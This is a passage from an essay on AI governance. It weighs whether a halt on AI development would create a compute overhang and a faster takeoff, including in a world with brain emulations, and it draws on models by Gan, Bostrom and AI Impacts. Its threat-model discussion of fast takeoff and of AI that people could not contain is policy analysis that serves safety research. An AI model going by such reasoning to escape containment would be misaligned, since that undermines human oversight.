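The takeoffs calculated for a five-year halt are probably too fast, because the equation ignores delays like a three-month training run. The calculation also assumes that AI developers regain their former share of the world's hardware, even though emulations would be using most of it. If developers got only a hundredth of their former share, a takeoff after a five-year halt with ten-month doubling would last 25 months, longer than with no halt. But AI that needed much less hardware than emulations could outbid them, so its share probably wouldn't stay that low.

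More hardware would also make the halt harder to maintain. In Gan's example, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. Other countries would have less time to respond, so they would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, well short of Plan A's five years. The numbers are illustrative, but any halt would have this problem if hardware kept growing.

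A halt would help emulations who were trying to make AI safe, because they could run experiments on the existing models, as long as governments allowed it. In Bostrom's scenario, emulations have to prepare for an AI that nobody has built.

### Would chips pile up?

People have argued for years about whether pausing AI creates an overhang, mostly without considering emulations. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on all AI progress. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can train much larger systems as soon as it ends, and progress is extremely rapid for a while. A comment on the LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives a numerical example. If each generation of graphics chips is four times as good as the last, and three generations appear during a three-year pause,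 a billion dollars will buy 64 times as much computing at the end of the pause as at the start.

Bostrom now shares the worry. Unlike his 2014 book, his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. In it, he often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, one danger he lists is a compute overhang that makes the eventual deployment more explosive.

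The most direct reply is that chipmakers build AI chips because AI companies buy them. If a halt made AI less profitable, investment would fall and the stock of chips would grow more slowly. Gan's models assume that computing grows regardless of policy, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists as a limitation. In the table above, slower growth corresponds to moving from the bottom row towards the top one.

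How well this reply works depends on what governments prohibit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", an enforceable limit on how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Companies could still sell their existing models and would need chips to run them. Demand for chips would fall much further under a ban on using AI for most jobs. An emulation economy would need this kind of ban, so the reply would be strongest in this case if there were no emulations.

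Another reply is that progress can't jump if developers have to build the machines first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre, designed for more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether developers would catch up with where they would have been without a pause or only resume their old rate of progress, and whether the limits would end suddenly or gradually. If progress only resumed at its old rate, the pause would delay powerful AI without making its arrival more abrupt.

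History offers some support for the sceptics. The AI Impacts post on other technologies reports no cases in which progress stopped and then jumped back to the old trend. The LessWrong discussion of the post mentions land speed records as a partial example and the US navy between the world wars as a possible one. But this is weak evidence about AI, because in a comparable case people would have to stop developing a technology while its main input kept getting much cheaper, and that can't have happened often.

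An overhang would not necessarily outweigh the benefits of a delay. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calls the rebound a second-order effect and says that, until people have looked at the details, they should doubt that it is larger than the direct effect of slowing down. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. Nobody has measured whether safety research is that productive, but if it is, a pause would have to cause a very harmful rebound to cancel the benefit.

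Gan finds a case in which the rebound helps. In this scenario, each month of using a risky model adds some danger, and so does each step to a stronger one. Developers have more computing after a pause, so they spend less time at each later level. A 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, because people spend the pause using a more dangerous model.

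This result depends on a step being no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. Gan acknowledges that if faster steps are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add to the risk. Bostrom fears a fast takeoff because people would have less time to react and more trouble containing the AI, which are also reasons to think that faster steps are more dangerous.

### Emulations would keep buying computers

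Emulations would weaken the reply about demand for chips, though this is an inference not found in any of these sources. Emulations run on computers, so their employers would keep buying computers however strictly governments limited AI. A ban on AI in most jobs would increase demand for emulations, since they could do that work instead. If each emulation used far more hardware than the AI it replaced, the ban could lead to more chips than the world would have had without it.

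The reply about construction times would also be weaker. After a halt in today's world, developers who wanted ten times as much computing might have to wait for new power supplies and chip factories. In an emulation economy, those would already exist. An AI project would only have to rent the machines and move its software onto them, though chips designed for emulations might be slow at training AI.

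Demand for chips could slump first, because early emulations, at $40,000 an hour, would be too expensive to replace the lost demand from AI companies. Making them affordable might take much better chips, which chipmakers would probably develop more slowly with less money coming in from AI. A strict halt could therefore delay the emulation economy for years, and little overhang would form in the meantime. The inference applies once emulations can pay for their own hardware.

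Much would then depend on how the halt ended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that the list of permitted AI activities would grow as people understood the systems better, and proposes lifting the halt only when there was good reason to believe that AI development wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Governments could phase in hardware too, letting AI use a tiny share at first and slowly raising it. They could plan this in advance, which they couldn't do if AI came from an unexpected discovery. But the plan would work only if nobody broke the rules, and someone with a stolen copy of a present-day model could run it on 8 to 16 chips.

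Emulations would also have strong reasons to oppose ending the halt, since AI could take their jobs and then their computers. If they had political power, they might keep the halt in place long after the safety problems were solved. In Hanson's slower model, each extra year would multiply the hardware stock by about 2.3, and AI could use all of that hardware if the halt later collapsed.
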